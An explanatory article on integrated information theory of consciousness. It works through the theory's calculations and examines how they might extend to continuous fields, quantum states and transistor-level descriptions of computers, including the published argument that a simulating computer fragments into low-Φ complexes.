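# Applying integrated information theory to physical fields and quantum systems instead of logic gates

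## What integrated information theory computes, and the kinds of system it was built for

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the first version in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. It grew out of his work with Gerald Edelman in the late 1990s on brain activity that is both unified and highly varied. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. The theory includes a procedure for calculating that structure, so someone who knew enough about a piece of matter could in principle work out whether it is conscious, how conscious it is, and what its experience is like.

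Researchers have run the full procedure only on small simulated networks of discrete units, mostly on/off units such as logic gates. Physicists, however, describe matter with continuous fields and quantum states. Several physicists and mathematicians, along with some of IIT's developers, have tried to adapt the calculation to these descriptions. How hard that is depends on the details of the calculation.

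### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi starts from experience and asks what must be true of every experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) give the current axioms, which are that experience exists and that it has five properties they hold no conceivable experience could lack. Each axiom becomes a requirement, or postulate, on the substrate, the set of physical units that underlies the experience.

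| Property of experience | Requirement on the substrate |
|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | The units must act on one another, within the system |
| Information: it is this specific experience | The present state must pick out one particular cause and one particular effect |
| Integration: it is a single whole | Separate parts, taken on their own, must fall short of what the whole does |
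| Exclusion: it is definite | There must be one set of units, at one scale, with nothing more or less |
| Composition: it has structure | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

IIT's proponents describe the move from the left column to the right as an inference to a good explanation. Both that inference and some of the axioms are open to dispute. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, accept exclusion as a reasonable assumption but point out that introspection does not make it obvious.

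The meaning of "physical" matters more for fields and quantum states. In IIT, something exists physically if it affects something and is affected by something, as an experimenter could establish by manipulating and observing. Albantakis and colleagues add that a table giving the probability of each next state from each present state ideally captures all of this, which would leave "neither room nor need to assume intrinsic properties or laws". Charge, mass and voltage then matter only through their effect on those probabilities. They also assume that an analysis should ideally start from the smallest units anyone can manipulate, a guideline they call atomism. IIT's formulas therefore start from a picture of matter as separate small units.

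### The calculation

The first step is to choose units. Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, requires only that a unit have at least two internal states, inputs that influence those states, and outputs that the states influence. Neurons and logic gates both qualify. Choosing units also involves choosing a grain, which is how finely to divide the system in space, in time and in the states of its units. For example, a neuron could be modeled with two states (silent, or firing at least once within a tenth of a second) or with 256 (one for each spike count from 0 to 255).

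The next step is to build a table of transition probabilities. An idealised experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states and records how often each state follows. A system of n binary units has 2ⁿ states, so the table has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns. The experimenter has to set the states because a system left to run may never visit some of them, and because two units can be correlated without either acting on the other. The table requires discrete time steps, a finite number of states, and a Markovian system, meaning one whose present state alone determines the probabilities of the next. The units must also be independent of one another given the previous state, with no unit acting on another instantaneously, so that the probability of a joint next state is the product of the probabilities for the single units.

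From the whole collection one then picks a candidate system, which may be any subset of the units, and holds everything outside it fixed in its present state. The question is now how much the candidate's present state constrains its own past and future. For a possible next state, let p be its probability given the present state. Let q be its average probability over all the states the system could have been in, with every state counted equally. The intrinsic information about that next state is

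p × log₂(p / q).

The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. The factor p in front lowers the score of a system that spreads its influence over many outcomes. IIT's developers call the unit an ibit, short for intrinsic bit, because values weighted by p do not add up as ordinary bits do. The next state with the highest score is the system's effect. A parallel calculation uses Bayes' rule to run the probabilities backwards and find the system's cause.

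Noise sharply lowers a system's integrated information. In *System Integrated Information* (2023), Marshall, Grasso and colleagues computed a score of 4 ibits for a network of four units whose next state was certain. When they made one unit noisy, so that it did what it should only 60% of the time, the score fell to 1.95 ibits.

Counting every state equally means using the maximum entropy distribution. *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) with Simple Maths* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Yan and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in elementary probability, and its version of the construction works with any starting distribution over states. IIT uses the uniform one because of its axiom of intrinsicality. An outside observer would record how often a system has visited each state in the past, but Tononi's group wants a quantity that does not depend on observers.

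To test for integration, the theory partitions the system, dividing it into parts and replacing connections between them with noise. A unit that has lost an input behaves as if that input were equally likely to take any of its possible values. A partition can cut a part's inputs, its outputs, or both. If it lowers the probability of the system's effect from p to p′, the loss is p × log₂(p / p′). The theory also calculates a loss for the system's cause and uses the smaller of the two losses.

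A system can be partitioned in many ways, and IIT uses the partition that causes the least loss, on the principle that a system is only as integrated as it is across its weakest division. Severing more connections tends to cause more loss, so IIT compares partitions by dividing each one's loss by the largest loss that the same partition could cause in any network of those units. Marshall and colleagues proved that this maximum equals the number of potential connections the partition severs. Without the division, the search would tend to separate single units and miss a weak connection between two large halves. The system integrated information, φs, is the loss across the selected partition before this division. If influence runs only one way through a network, some partition causes no loss and φs is zero. Under IIT, a purely feed-forward network therefore has no consciousness, regardless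 of what it can do.

Many overlapping sets of units can have φs above zero, but exclusion allows only one of them to count. The set with the highest φs becomes a complex, a separate substrate of consciousness, and the sets that overlap it are ruled out. The search then repeats on the remaining units. In an eight-unit example from Marshall and colleagues, the network divides into three complexes: a single unit with φs of 0.49, a cluster of five with 0.12, and a pair with 0.06. A set can be a complex however small its φs is, as long as the value is above zero and higher than that of any remaining set that overlaps it. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, neither becomes a complex.

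Integration must then be compared across grains in the same way. Tononi lists spatial grains from quarks through atoms and neurons to brain areas, and temporal grains from microseconds to minutes. In the theory, the grain at which integration peaks is the one that exists for the system. Marshall and colleagues skip this step for simplicity and use only the grain they started with. Nobody has done this search for a real object, and Barrett and colleagues write that nobody has even investigated how to do it.

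### φs, the cause-effect structure and Φ

IIT locates consciousness in a complex, and uses a second calculation inside the complex to determine what the experience is like. A mechanism is any subset of the complex's units in their present state, and a purview is any subset whose past or future state the mechanism constrains. The probability distribution that the mechanism gives over the purview's states is a repertoire. If every way of partitioning the mechanism's links to its purviews loses information, on both the cause side and the effect side, the mechanism contributes a distinction with its own value of integrated information. Distinctions whose causes or effects specify the same state for the same units form relations, which also have values. The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with the experience. The sum of their values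 is Φ, or big phi, the quantity of consciousness.

φs and Φ can come far apart. Albantakis and colleagues computed a ring of six units, each copying its neighbour with slight noise. Its φs was a respectable 1.74 ibits but its Φ was only 7.65, because a ring supports nothing beyond six simple distinctions and a few relations. A six-unit lattice with richer wiring had 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations, for a Φ of 6,747.

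Another example shows how much IIT's results depend on the division into units. Three networks, each made of three binary units, pass through the same cycle of eight overall states. They differ in which pattern of ones and zeros represents each step, and therefore in how the units must be wired. The first has a Φ of 21.01. The second has the same φs as the first but a Φ of 3.64. The third has a φs of zero and splits into two smaller complexes. The sequence of overall states, without the division into units, is not enough to tell the three networks apart. This could be a problem for any version of IIT that starts from a description of matter not already divided into units.

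### Two units that copy each other

The smallest useful example has two binary units, A and B. At each step, A takes on B's previous state and B takes on A's, which engineers call a swap. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, the system alternates between the states (1,0) and (0,1). McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, chose this system as the simplest to which IIT assigns some consciousness.

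If the system starts in (1,0), its next state is certainly (0,1), so p = 1. The chance of (0,1) averaged over the four possible starting states is 1/4, so the intrinsic information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. The intrinsic information on the cause side is also 2 ibits, since only (0,1) could have led to (1,0).

If noise replaces the connection from B to A, B still copies A and becomes 1 for certain, but A becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chance of reaching (0,1) falls from 1 to 1/2, so the loss is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. Noise on both connections lowers the probability to 1/4, for a loss of 2 ibits.

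The first cut loses 1 ibit across one connection and the second loses 2 across two, so they tie at 1 ibit per connection. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the partition with the larger total loss. Under IIT 4.0, φs is therefore 2 ibits, even though making a single connection noisy loses only 1.

The structure is just as small. A on its own has B as both its cause and its effect, which gives a distinction of 1 ibit. Because the cause and the effect concern the same unit in the same state, the distinction also has a relation with itself, which adds another 1 ibit. B also contributes 2 ibits, so Φ = 4, the value McQueen and colleagues report for IIT 4.0.

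### Versions of the theory

The Φ of the copying pair depends on the version of the theory. Version 2.0, from 2008, considered only causes and compared probability distributions with a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Version 3.0, presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), also counted effects. It compared distributions with the earth mover's distance, which is the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Its Φ was the change that the least damaging cut makes to the system's structure of causes and effects. Version 4.0 introduced the p × log₂ formula, used φs to identify complexes, and redefined Φ as a sum over distinctions and relations. Φ in a 2014 paper is therefore a different quantity from Φ in a 2022 paper. McQueen and colleagues give the copying pair a Φ of 2 in version 2.0 and 4 in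 version 4.0; for version 3.0, their paper gives 1 in one passage and 2 in another.

A more recent change reverses this result. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a system must also have alternatives available to it. If its next state is certain, the system has only one option from its own perspective and so cannot make a difference to itself. They measure these alternatives by −log₂ p and cap φs at that value. For the perfect copying pair, p is 1, so the cap is 0 and φs falls from 2 to 0.

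Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, worked out the exact value for a ring of n units that each copy their neighbour correctly with probability η:

φs = min{2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η}.

The first term is the loss from cutting two connections, and the second is the new ceiling. For the copying pair, φs is zero when copying is either perfect or pure chance. It is about 0.66 ibits when each copy succeeds three times in four, and the formula peaks at roughly 0.75 ibits for a success rate near 77%. The new ceiling also lowers φs in systems that are reliable but imperfect. In the six-unit ring, each unit copies correctly about 98% of the time, and the ceiling would reduce φs from 1.74 to about 0.16.

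The revision also changes the grain, or level of detail, at which some systems score highest. Mayner and colleagues revisit a pair of noisy gates that each roughly compute AND (on only if both inputs are on). At an error rate of 5%, the pair scored higher as one larger unit under the earlier measure. Under the new measure, the two separate gates score higher at that error rate, and the merged unit scores higher only above 9.6%. Anyone who extends IIT to new kinds of matter has to choose a version of the theory first, and the published extensions do not all use the same one.

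### Three descriptions of matter

All of these examples use discrete, memoryless units. A state is a list of symbols, such as (1,0), and time is a count of steps. A finite table gives the probability of each possible next state given the present one. This description suits a logic circuit on paper, and neuroscientists often find it good enough for a simplified network of neurons. It makes intervening easy, because each symbol can in theory be set without changing the others, and it makes averaging easy, because the states can be counted.

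A field, by contrast, has a value at every point in space and time. The temperature in a room is one number at each point, while the electromagnetic field has an electric and a magnetic part, each with a strength and a direction. A field's state at a single moment is a function over space, which takes infinitely many numbers to write down, and each number can vary continuously. Differential equations govern how the field changes. In Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, the rate of change at a point depends on the field and any currents at that point and immediately around it. This description doesn't divide the field into units, and it has no "next" moment because there is always another instant between any two. Anyone applying the theory has to choose the units and the time step. The classical equations are also deterministic, so an exact description of the field would run into the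 same ceiling that reduces the perfect copying pair to zero, unless uncertainty enters from outside or from a coarser description.

Quantum systems need a third description. The simplest quantum system is the qubit, which has two basis states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, corresponding to the 0 and 1 of a binary unit. It can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. If the weights are equal in size, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with a probability of one half each. The weights are complex numbers and can cancel one another, which distinguishes a superposition from ignorance about whether the state is 0 or 1. Physicists represent both situations with a density matrix, a square table of complex numbers. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the basis states, and its off-diagonal entries describe the superposition. When the off-diagonal entries are zero and the diagonal entries are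 all equal, the system is in the maximally mixed state. This is the quantum counterpart of the maximum entropy distribution, so it is an obvious candidate for the "noise" in a quantum partition.

An isolated quantum system changes by unitary evolution, a reversible transformation that loses no information. One example is the swap, which McQueen and colleagues apply to one qubit in state |0⟩ and another in an equal superposition, so that the two qubits exchange states. They also distinguish a system's state from the rule that changes it. IIT's diagrams tend to blur this distinction because a logic gate in them both has a state and carries out a rule. In quantum theory, a qubit can be in a superposition, but the rule that acts on it cannot.

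Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their joint state cannot be described by giving a separate state for each. In an equal superposition of |00⟩ and |11⟩, for example, the state of the pair is completely specified, yet each qubit taken alone is maximally mixed, as uncertain as a coin toss. With classical units, knowing the state of the whole means knowing the state of every unit. A swap does not entangle two qubits that start out independent, but a controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit when the other is |1⟩, can. Although integrated information theory is about wholes that exceed their parts, its classical procedure calculates the probabilities of the whole by multiplying those of the units, which discards the correlations between entangled qubits.

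IIT's claim has no such limits. Barrett and colleagues put it in terms of an arbitrary patch of matter: a patch is conscious if its φs is higher than that of every other patch overlapping it, and the winning patches tile all of space without gaps. The formulas accept only the first kind of description. They divide by the number of possible states, and a field has infinitely many. Nor can one simply spread probability evenly over a continuous quantity, Barrett and colleagues note, unless it has hard upper and lower limits. (They argue on further grounds, to do with memory, that Φ is undefined for real systems in general.)

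Even if neurons or transistors make perfectly good units, IIT still needs some description of matter at the finest level, because its rule for choosing a grain requires comparing that grain with all the others, including the finest. Perhaps that finest level is discrete. Barrett and colleagues allow that space and time may break up into steps at the Planck scale, far below anything physicists can observe. But they add that field theories describe the world at every observable scale, and that IIT does not base its discrete units on any claim about quantum-level reality. Near the end of their paper, Albantakis and colleagues list ways in which IIT might turn out to be wrong, and the first is that a discrete, finite set of "atomic" units may be incompatible with current physics.

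## A transistor treated as a binary unit

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed application of IIT to a machine, analyses a small digital computer as a network of on/off units. It concludes that a computer could reproduce all of a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without reproducing the person's experience. The processors that run AI systems consist of transistors, which engineers also describe as on or off. Whether IIT can use that description depends on what the description leaves out.

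### How a transistor comes to act as a switch

Nearly all the transistors in a processor are field-effect transistors. Current flows between two terminals through a thin channel of silicon. A third terminal, the gate, sits behind an insulating layer, and its voltage creates an electric field that draws charge carriers into the channel or drives them out. (A logic gate is something else, a small circuit of several transistors.)

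The gate voltage can take any value between zero and the supply voltage, which is around 0.7 volts in a recent chip, and the current varies smoothly with the gate voltage. Below the threshold voltage, the current falls exponentially, at room temperature by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. It never reaches zero, so a transistor that is "off" still leaks. The threshold isn't a sharp boundary, and engineers define it in several slightly different ways.

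The current consists of many particles. Holding a small point in the circuit with a capacitance of one femtofarad at 0.7 volts takes the charge of about 4,400 electrons. Carriers in the silicon scatter off the vibrating crystal roughly every tenth of a picosecond, and their random motion makes the voltage fluctuate, typically by √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance. At this point in the circuit, the fluctuation is about 2 millivolts.

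Binary behaviour comes from the way designers combine transistors. The simplest logic gate, an inverter, has two transistors, one connecting the output to the supply and the other connecting it to ground. The output is high when the input is low, and vice versa. The output changes steeply with the input in the middle of the input range but hardly at all near either end, so an input that is 50 millivolts off produces a much smaller error in the output, and the next gate receives a cleaner signal.

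Designers specify which voltages a gate may output for each binary value and which it must accept. For example, a gate might be guaranteed to output less than 0.05 volts for a 0 and to read any input below 0.25 volts as a 0. The difference of 0.2 volts is the noise margin. A thermal fluctuation would have to be 100 times its typical size to cross this margin, which will not happen in the lifetime of the universe. The errors that do occur in chips have other causes, such as cosmic rays and dips in the supply voltage.

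The binary description also divides time into clock cycles. At three billion cycles a second, each cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond. During that time, a switching voltage passes through every value between low and high, and some gates flip back and forth before they settle. Storage circuits sample the result when the clock ticks. Describing a transistor as on or off once per cycle is accurate for the voltages at those moments, but it leaves out most of what happens between them.

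### Four units and the computer that simulates them

Findlay and colleagues compared two networks of simple on/off units. One is a target system of four units, labelled P, Q, R and S, and the other is a basic stored-program computer that simulates it. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives the computer's size as 117 units and describes how it works. Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and the program holds the target's table of transition probabilities. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, combines the two to find the next state, and a clock tells the registers when to update. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

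Under IIT, the target is a single complex, with many distinctions and relations and a Φ that is high for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi et al., 2022) lists the memory registers and the clock among the parts with φs above zero, and describes the whole computer as an aggregate of "dust".

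Marshall and colleagues then changed the target to a four-unit system running Rule 110, a simple update rule that can in principle carry out any computation. The target's cause-effect structure changed substantially, but the structures of the computer simulating it stayed simple and much the same. The researchers argue that a larger computer of the same design could simulate any system and would still fragment, because its architecture funnels influence through a few bottlenecks.

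The bottlenecks also made the calculation feasible. A network of 117 binary units has 2¹¹⁷ states, or about 10³⁵, too many to check one by one. Marshall and colleagues say the bottlenecks permit computational shortcuts that would not work for more densely wired hardware. They limit their conclusion to conventional computers and leave open what IIT would imply about brain-like or quantum hardware.

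*Only what exists can cause* describes the model's 117 units as logic gates, not transistors. An ordinary two-input gate such as a NAND takes four transistors, so the model is already a level above the on/off transistor, which itself simplifies the silicon.

### Does the analysis assume its own units?

Tononi's group holds that consciousness depends on the physical system, not on what it represents. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that simulating a brain doesn't make a computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. But the physical computer is as real as a brain, so IIT has to assess it by its own causes and effects.

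But "on" and "off" are also part of a description. A designer has sorted a continuous range of voltages into two classes and arranged for the differences within each class not to matter. If the simulated brain doesn't count in IIT because it exists only under a description, treating the logic diagram differently requires a reason. An analysis that starts with 117 binary units assumes that those are the units the silicon really has, which is part of what the analysis should establish.

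Engineers can decide that the low voltage stands for 1, which turns every AND gate into an OR gate. This convention doesn't change φs, which depends on probabilities and not on labels. But sorting the voltages into two classes can change φs, because it fixes how many states there are and which transitions the table can contain.

Ideally that table comes from experiment, but Marshall and colleagues say that for artificial systems researchers can derive it directly from the architecture and the update rules. The two methods don't always give the same table. The standard memory cell in a processor's fast memory stores a bit in two inverters, A and B, each feeding the other. Under the update rule, each inverter takes the opposite of the other's last state. A cell at (1,0) or (0,1) therefore stays there, while one forced into (1,1) would alternate between (0,0) and (1,1) forever.

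A real memory cell would not do this. If an experimenter pulls both voltages high and releases them, both fall towards the middle of the range, and then noise or a slight mismatch between the transistors tips the cell into (1,0) or (0,1). The rule therefore gets two of the table's four rows wrong. The measured table also violates IIT's independence condition, because the next states of A and B are always opposite. A shorter time step would help, but the cell would then pass through voltages that are neither on nor off.

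Designers can ignore this because their circuits never put the cell into (1,1) on purpose. It still matters in an IIT calculation, which gives equal weight to every possible state, including those the system never visits.

Adam Barrett's 2014 paper, *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, makes the general argument with a simpler device, a light sensor called a photodiode. In the 2008 version of the theory, the photodiode has 1 bit of intrinsic information because it is either on or off. But the electrons in its wire fluctuate among many states. The electromagnetic field of the diode and its circuit has two stable configurations, each of which rules out a great many others the field could have. Barrett argues that, described this way, the photodiode generates some amount of information other than 1 bit.

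Barrett doesn't give the amount of information, because no formula for fields existed. To illustrate with made-up numbers, picking out one of two possibilities gives 1 bit, while picking out one of 1,024 gives 10. Barrett concludes that information can be intrinsic only to fundamental physical entities, and he proposes a version of IIT for fields. The photodiode example doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows that the amount of information changes with the description, which is a problem only if IIT has no way of its own to choose among descriptions.

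### IIT's rule for choosing units

IIT's proponents would reply that no observer chooses the units, because the theory has a rule for determining them. William Marshall, Graham Findlay and colleagues set it out in *Intrinsic units* (2024). A candidate unit must be "maximally irreducible within", meaning that its φs as a system is higher than that of any combination of its constituents. Among the sets of units that pass this test, the rule selects the one that gives the whole system the highest φs. A unit can consist of many smaller units and take several small time steps to update.

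Without the first condition, someone could group unconnected parts, call the group a unit and get an integrated system from parts that are not integrated. Albantakis and colleagues describe this as making "something out of nothing". In their account, a candidate unit that fails this condition breaks down into its constituents.

Mayner and colleagues summarise how to score a larger unit. The researcher starts from the table for the smallest units, discounts connections that are extrinsic to the system, and extends the table to sequences of small time steps, then averages over the surroundings and compresses the sequences into the states of the larger unit. In their example, taken from *Intrinsic units*, the merged pair of noisy AND gates is on only when both gates are on. The pair passes the first condition at every error rate they considered, from 0 to 50%, including those at which the separate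 gates score higher.

The memory cell allows a rough test of the on/off description under this rule. When the cell is in (1,0), its next state is certain and its previous state must have been (1,0), so, like the copying pair, it has a φs of 2 ibits in the 2022 version of IIT 4.0. Recording each voltage to the nearest millivolt instead gives about 700 states per inverter. An idealised inverter then produces one fixed high output for any input in the lower half of the range, and one fixed low output for any input in the upper half.

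On the effect side nothing changes. The next state is still certain, and its average probability over all starting states is still 1/4, which gives 2 ibits. On the cause side, any of 350 × 350 = 122,500 earlier states could have led to the present one. The formula multiplies the logarithm by the probability of the particular cause, which is now 1/122,500, so the cause information is

(1/122,500) × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.00002 ibits.

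Because φs takes the smaller of the two sides' values, the on/off description scores more than 100,000 times higher. An inverter erases small differences between voltages, so those differences are poor causes, and IIT's formula gives a lower score to a description that includes them. The result therefore doesn't depend on the designer's intentions, which makes it a good reply to the objection that "on" and "off" are arbitrary ways to group voltages.

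The test still assumes that A and B are the right pieces of matter. Each is a pair of transistors with thousands of charge carriers, and the rule requires each pair to be more irreducible than anything inside it.

### Below the logic gate

Nobody has run the search from the physics of the semiconductor upwards. Barrett and colleagues point out that the toy models researchers use tacitly assume that their components have no smaller parts. Even the first step of the search would be hard, because four binary units have 16 joint states, but four voltages recorded to the nearest millivolt have about 240 billion, without counting the states of any electrons. Levels of description at which a system has memory also pose an unsolved problem.

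The case against conscious computers therefore relies on how they are wired. A logic gate typically has only a few inputs and outputs, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections. Tononi and Koch suspect for this reason that a computer would break down into many mini-complexes with low Φ, at the very fast timescale of its clock. Findlay and colleagues' calculation supports that suspicion for one design. Marshall and colleagues add that treating registers or processing units as single larger units doesn't help, because the bottlenecks remain and the computer's intrinsic units don't match the functions it performs.

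The wiring diagram is also part of the designer's description. It shows influence running one way, from a gate's inputs to its output, but in the silicon a changing output affects the input through the small capacitance between them. Neighbouring wires disturb one another, and all the gates share power lines and heat. Noise margins keep these effects from changing the ones and zeros, but the effects remain in the voltages. φs is exactly zero only if some cut makes no difference, and a real chip may have no such cut.

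This probably doesn't make the chip a single conscious whole. Its φs might be above zero, but weak links would limit it, and small regions with strong internal interactions should have higher φs, which would rule out the whole chip. Random motion also makes a single whole unlikely. A crude estimate treats 4,400 electrons as binary units, each with a next state that is at most 60% predictable. The most likely joint next state then has a probability of at most 0.6⁴⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁷⁶. The formula for φs multiplies by this probability, so φs would be indistinguishable from zero even if the partition severed all 19 million possible connections. Two electrons with any appreciable influence on each other would have higher φs than the whole collection.

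Electrons aren't binary units, and quantum mechanics implies that they can't be tracked individually, so the figure means little. Still, it suggests that a transistor might not qualify as a unit at all. Perhaps intermediate units between electrons and the transistor, each averaging away some of the noise, could solve this problem, but someone would have to show that they qualify too.

In a well-known 2014 criticism of IIT, however, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed to grids of logic gates. Barrett and colleagues accept that the Φ of a grid with each gate connected to its nearest neighbours grows without limit as gates are added, even if every gate is inactive. They suggest that an inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space. The atoms in a silicon crystal also form a regular lattice and interact with their neighbours in both directions, so a stretch of crystal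 might form a large complex, unrelated to the program, if thermal noise didn't destroy its integration.

Barrett and colleagues read IIT as implying that substrates of consciousness tile space and time without gaps, so every piece of matter contributes to exactly one substrate at any moment. The boundaries shift as matter moves and interacts. They expect nearly all of these substrates to be what Tononi and colleagues call ontological dust, with cause-effect structures that contain almost nothing, and a substantial experience to appear only where matter has a very complex arrangement. Barrett and colleagues don't regard this as a defect in the theory, and they suggest calling the dust "proto-conscious" for readers who find it hard to accept.

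"Without gaps" may be too strong. A unit that is not on a feedback loop belongs to no complex, so the claim holds only if influence runs both ways everywhere at the finest level. But if the reading is roughly right, the chip described more finely would contain far more than 24 substrates, all tiny. The practical conclusion would hardly change, since nothing in the chip would have an experience like a person's.

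The problem would be more serious for Findlay and colleagues' comparison of an integrated four-unit target with a fragmented computer. If someone built the target out of transistors, its four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, would contain the same silicon as the computer's. A search that broke the computer's gates into tiny fragments could do the same to the target's. Both systems would then be fragmented, and the example would no longer show a conscious system and an unconscious one doing the same thing.

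### Noise and the revised formula

The 2025 revision of φs adds a cap of −log₂ p, which makes the choice of description matter even more. If Findlay and colleagues' networks are treated as perfectly reliable, like idealized logic gates, the revised formula gives zero for the target as well as the computer. Marshall and colleagues propose building indeterminism into both the target and the computer in future comparisons.

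Mayner and colleagues calculate how much noise maximizes φs for a single unit that tends to keep its present state. The maximum is 0.427 ibits, reached when the unit keeps its state 74.4% of the time. Computer memory has to be far more reliable than that. If each inverter in the memory cell makes one error in 10¹⁵ steps, the cell's φs is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ ibits.

Under the revised formula, the millivolt description has a far higher φs than the on/off description, reversing the large advantage that the on/off description had under the 2022 formula. With thermal noise of 2 millivolts, the most likely reading for each voltage has a probability of only about 20%, so the cell has many alternatives and the cap no longer matters. The cause side still limits φs to the order of 0.00001 ibits, but that is billions of times the value for the on/off description.

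In the published version of their paper, Mayner and colleagues note that a coarser description can itself supply alternatives, because many microscopic configurations correspond to one larger state and lead to different outcomes. They expect that larger units will often have more alternatives than their parts. Digital logic is an exception by design, because its noise margins are meant to ensure that all configurations counted as "on" lead to the same result. This removes the uncertainty that the revised formula requires.

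### Neurons have the same problem

The objection about units applies equally to brains, since a binary description of a neuron leaves out the continuous voltage across its membrane. Changing that voltage by a tenth of a volt over an ordinary cell body moves millions of ions. The crude estimate for electrons would be even worse for so many ions. Barrett and colleagues point out that one can subdivide a neuron's structure many times, down to individual particles. If a finer description breaks a transistor into tiny separate parts, IIT's proponents need to explain why it doesn't do the same to a neuron.

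They could say that neurons are noisier than transistors, which helps under the revised formula, and that cortical wiring is denser. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that neurons are the brain's units. For brains, there is at least some outside evidence. Marshall and colleagues predict that the size and timescale of the brain's units should match the finest differences people can consciously perceive, which psychologists can measure. If the best-scoring units turned out to be molecules updating every nanosecond, that would count against the theory. There is no comparable check for a chip, because nobody knows independently of the theory whether it experiences anything or how fine-grained any experience would be.

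## Whether Φ is defined for a real physical system

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that for physical systems in general the formula for Φ doesn't give a value at all. Most complaints about Φ instead concern how hard it is to calculate, since the computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of units, but a faster computer wouldn't fix the problem they describe. Because IIT treats Φ as a basic property of matter, comparable to mass or charge, they hold that it should be defined for every physical system and that no other formula should fit the axioms equally well.

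Their target is version 3.0. Version 4.0 escapes some of their objections but not all of them.

### What the formula needs

Let X₀ be the state of a system one step ago and X₁ its state now. IIT imagines that every past state was equally likely and asks which pairs of past and present states would then occur, and how often:

P(X₀, X₁) = P(X₁ | X₀) × Pᵤ(X₀).

Pᵤ is the uniform distribution, and the system's dynamics supply the other factor. To find what the present state implies about the past, one takes the probability of each past state paired with the actual present state and divides it by the total for all such pairs. The same calculation for each part of a partitioned system, with the results multiplied together, gives the past as the separate parts would specify it. Integrated information across the partition is the distance between the two distributions. (The full Φ of version 3.0 compares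 whole cause-effect structures, but it uses the same ingredients.)

Calculating Φ requires a measure of distance, a uniform distribution over past states, and transition probabilities that don't depend on anything earlier than X₀. Barrett and Mediano find problems with all three requirements.

### Choosing a distance

The earth mover's distance in version 3.0 depends on how far probability has to move between states, so it requires a defined distance between any two states. For binary units, this is the number of units that differ. Barrett and Mediano point out that units with more than two states allow several reasonable distances, and that the theory provides no basis for choosing one.

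Suppose the two units that copy each other have three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and are now in state (2,0). Their previous state must have been (0,2). Each unit's present state gives no information about its own past, so after the partition all nine past states are equally likely. The earth mover's distance is then the average distance from those nine states to (0,2), and its value for this same system depends on how distance between states is defined. It is 2 if the differences in level are added, 1.63 if straight-line distance is used, 1.44 if only the larger difference is counted, and 1.33 if distance is the number of units that differ, as for binary units.

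The earth mover's distance is also one of many ways to compare distributions. Barrett and Mediano cite simulations in which related measures behaved very differently depending on such choices, even on small networks.

Version 4.0 removes most of this problem. Its formula, p × log₂(p / q), uses the probability of one particular state and does not depend on the distance between states. The three-level pair has a φs of 2 log₂ 3, or about 3.17 ibits, however its levels are named or spaced. Marshall and colleagues add that this measure of intrinsic information is the only one that satisfies the postulates of existence, intrinsicality and information.

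That uniqueness depends on how one turns the postulates into mathematics, and it doesn't cover every later step of the calculation. The 2025 revision kept the postulates but added an upper limit that lowers the value for the binary copying pair from 2 ibits to 0. The theory therefore still doesn't meet Barrett and Mediano's demand that there be no rival formula, although their specific complaint about distances no longer applies.

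### Eighty-three values for two gates

Version 3.0 can also fail to give a unique Φ for a tiny discrete system with no memory. One example is an AND gate and an OR gate, each receiving the outputs of both, when both are off. The AND gate is off unless both gates were on a moment ago, so its state leaves three equally likely previous states of the two gates.

The theory has to assign the AND gate a single cause, the set of units whose past it constrains most irreducibly. Three candidates tie with a score of 1/6: the AND gate alone, the OR gate alone, and the two together. Each has a different repertoire, and version 3.0 calculates Φ from the distance between repertoires before and after a cut, so the choice of cause changes Φ. Counting all such ties, the intact system has 81 possible structures and each cut system has nine. The combinations give 83 different values of Φ. One of them is zero,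 so the definition doesn't determine whether the two gates are conscious.

Other small networks have the same problem. A three-unit network from a model of the yeast cell cycle has a published Φ of 0.09, but 244 values between 0 and 0.83 fit the definition equally well. Oizumi and colleagues suggested choosing the largest of the tied sets, which doesn't help when the tied sets are the same size. Another proposal is to reject every tied candidate, but this gives the AND and OR gates a Φ of zero even though each affects the other.

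Albantakis and colleagues use a different rule in version 4.0, based on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". If several causes or effects tie, the system has the combination that produces the largest Φ. A finite list of numbers has only one largest value, so the rule guarantees a unique Φ for a finite system once its units and grain are settled.

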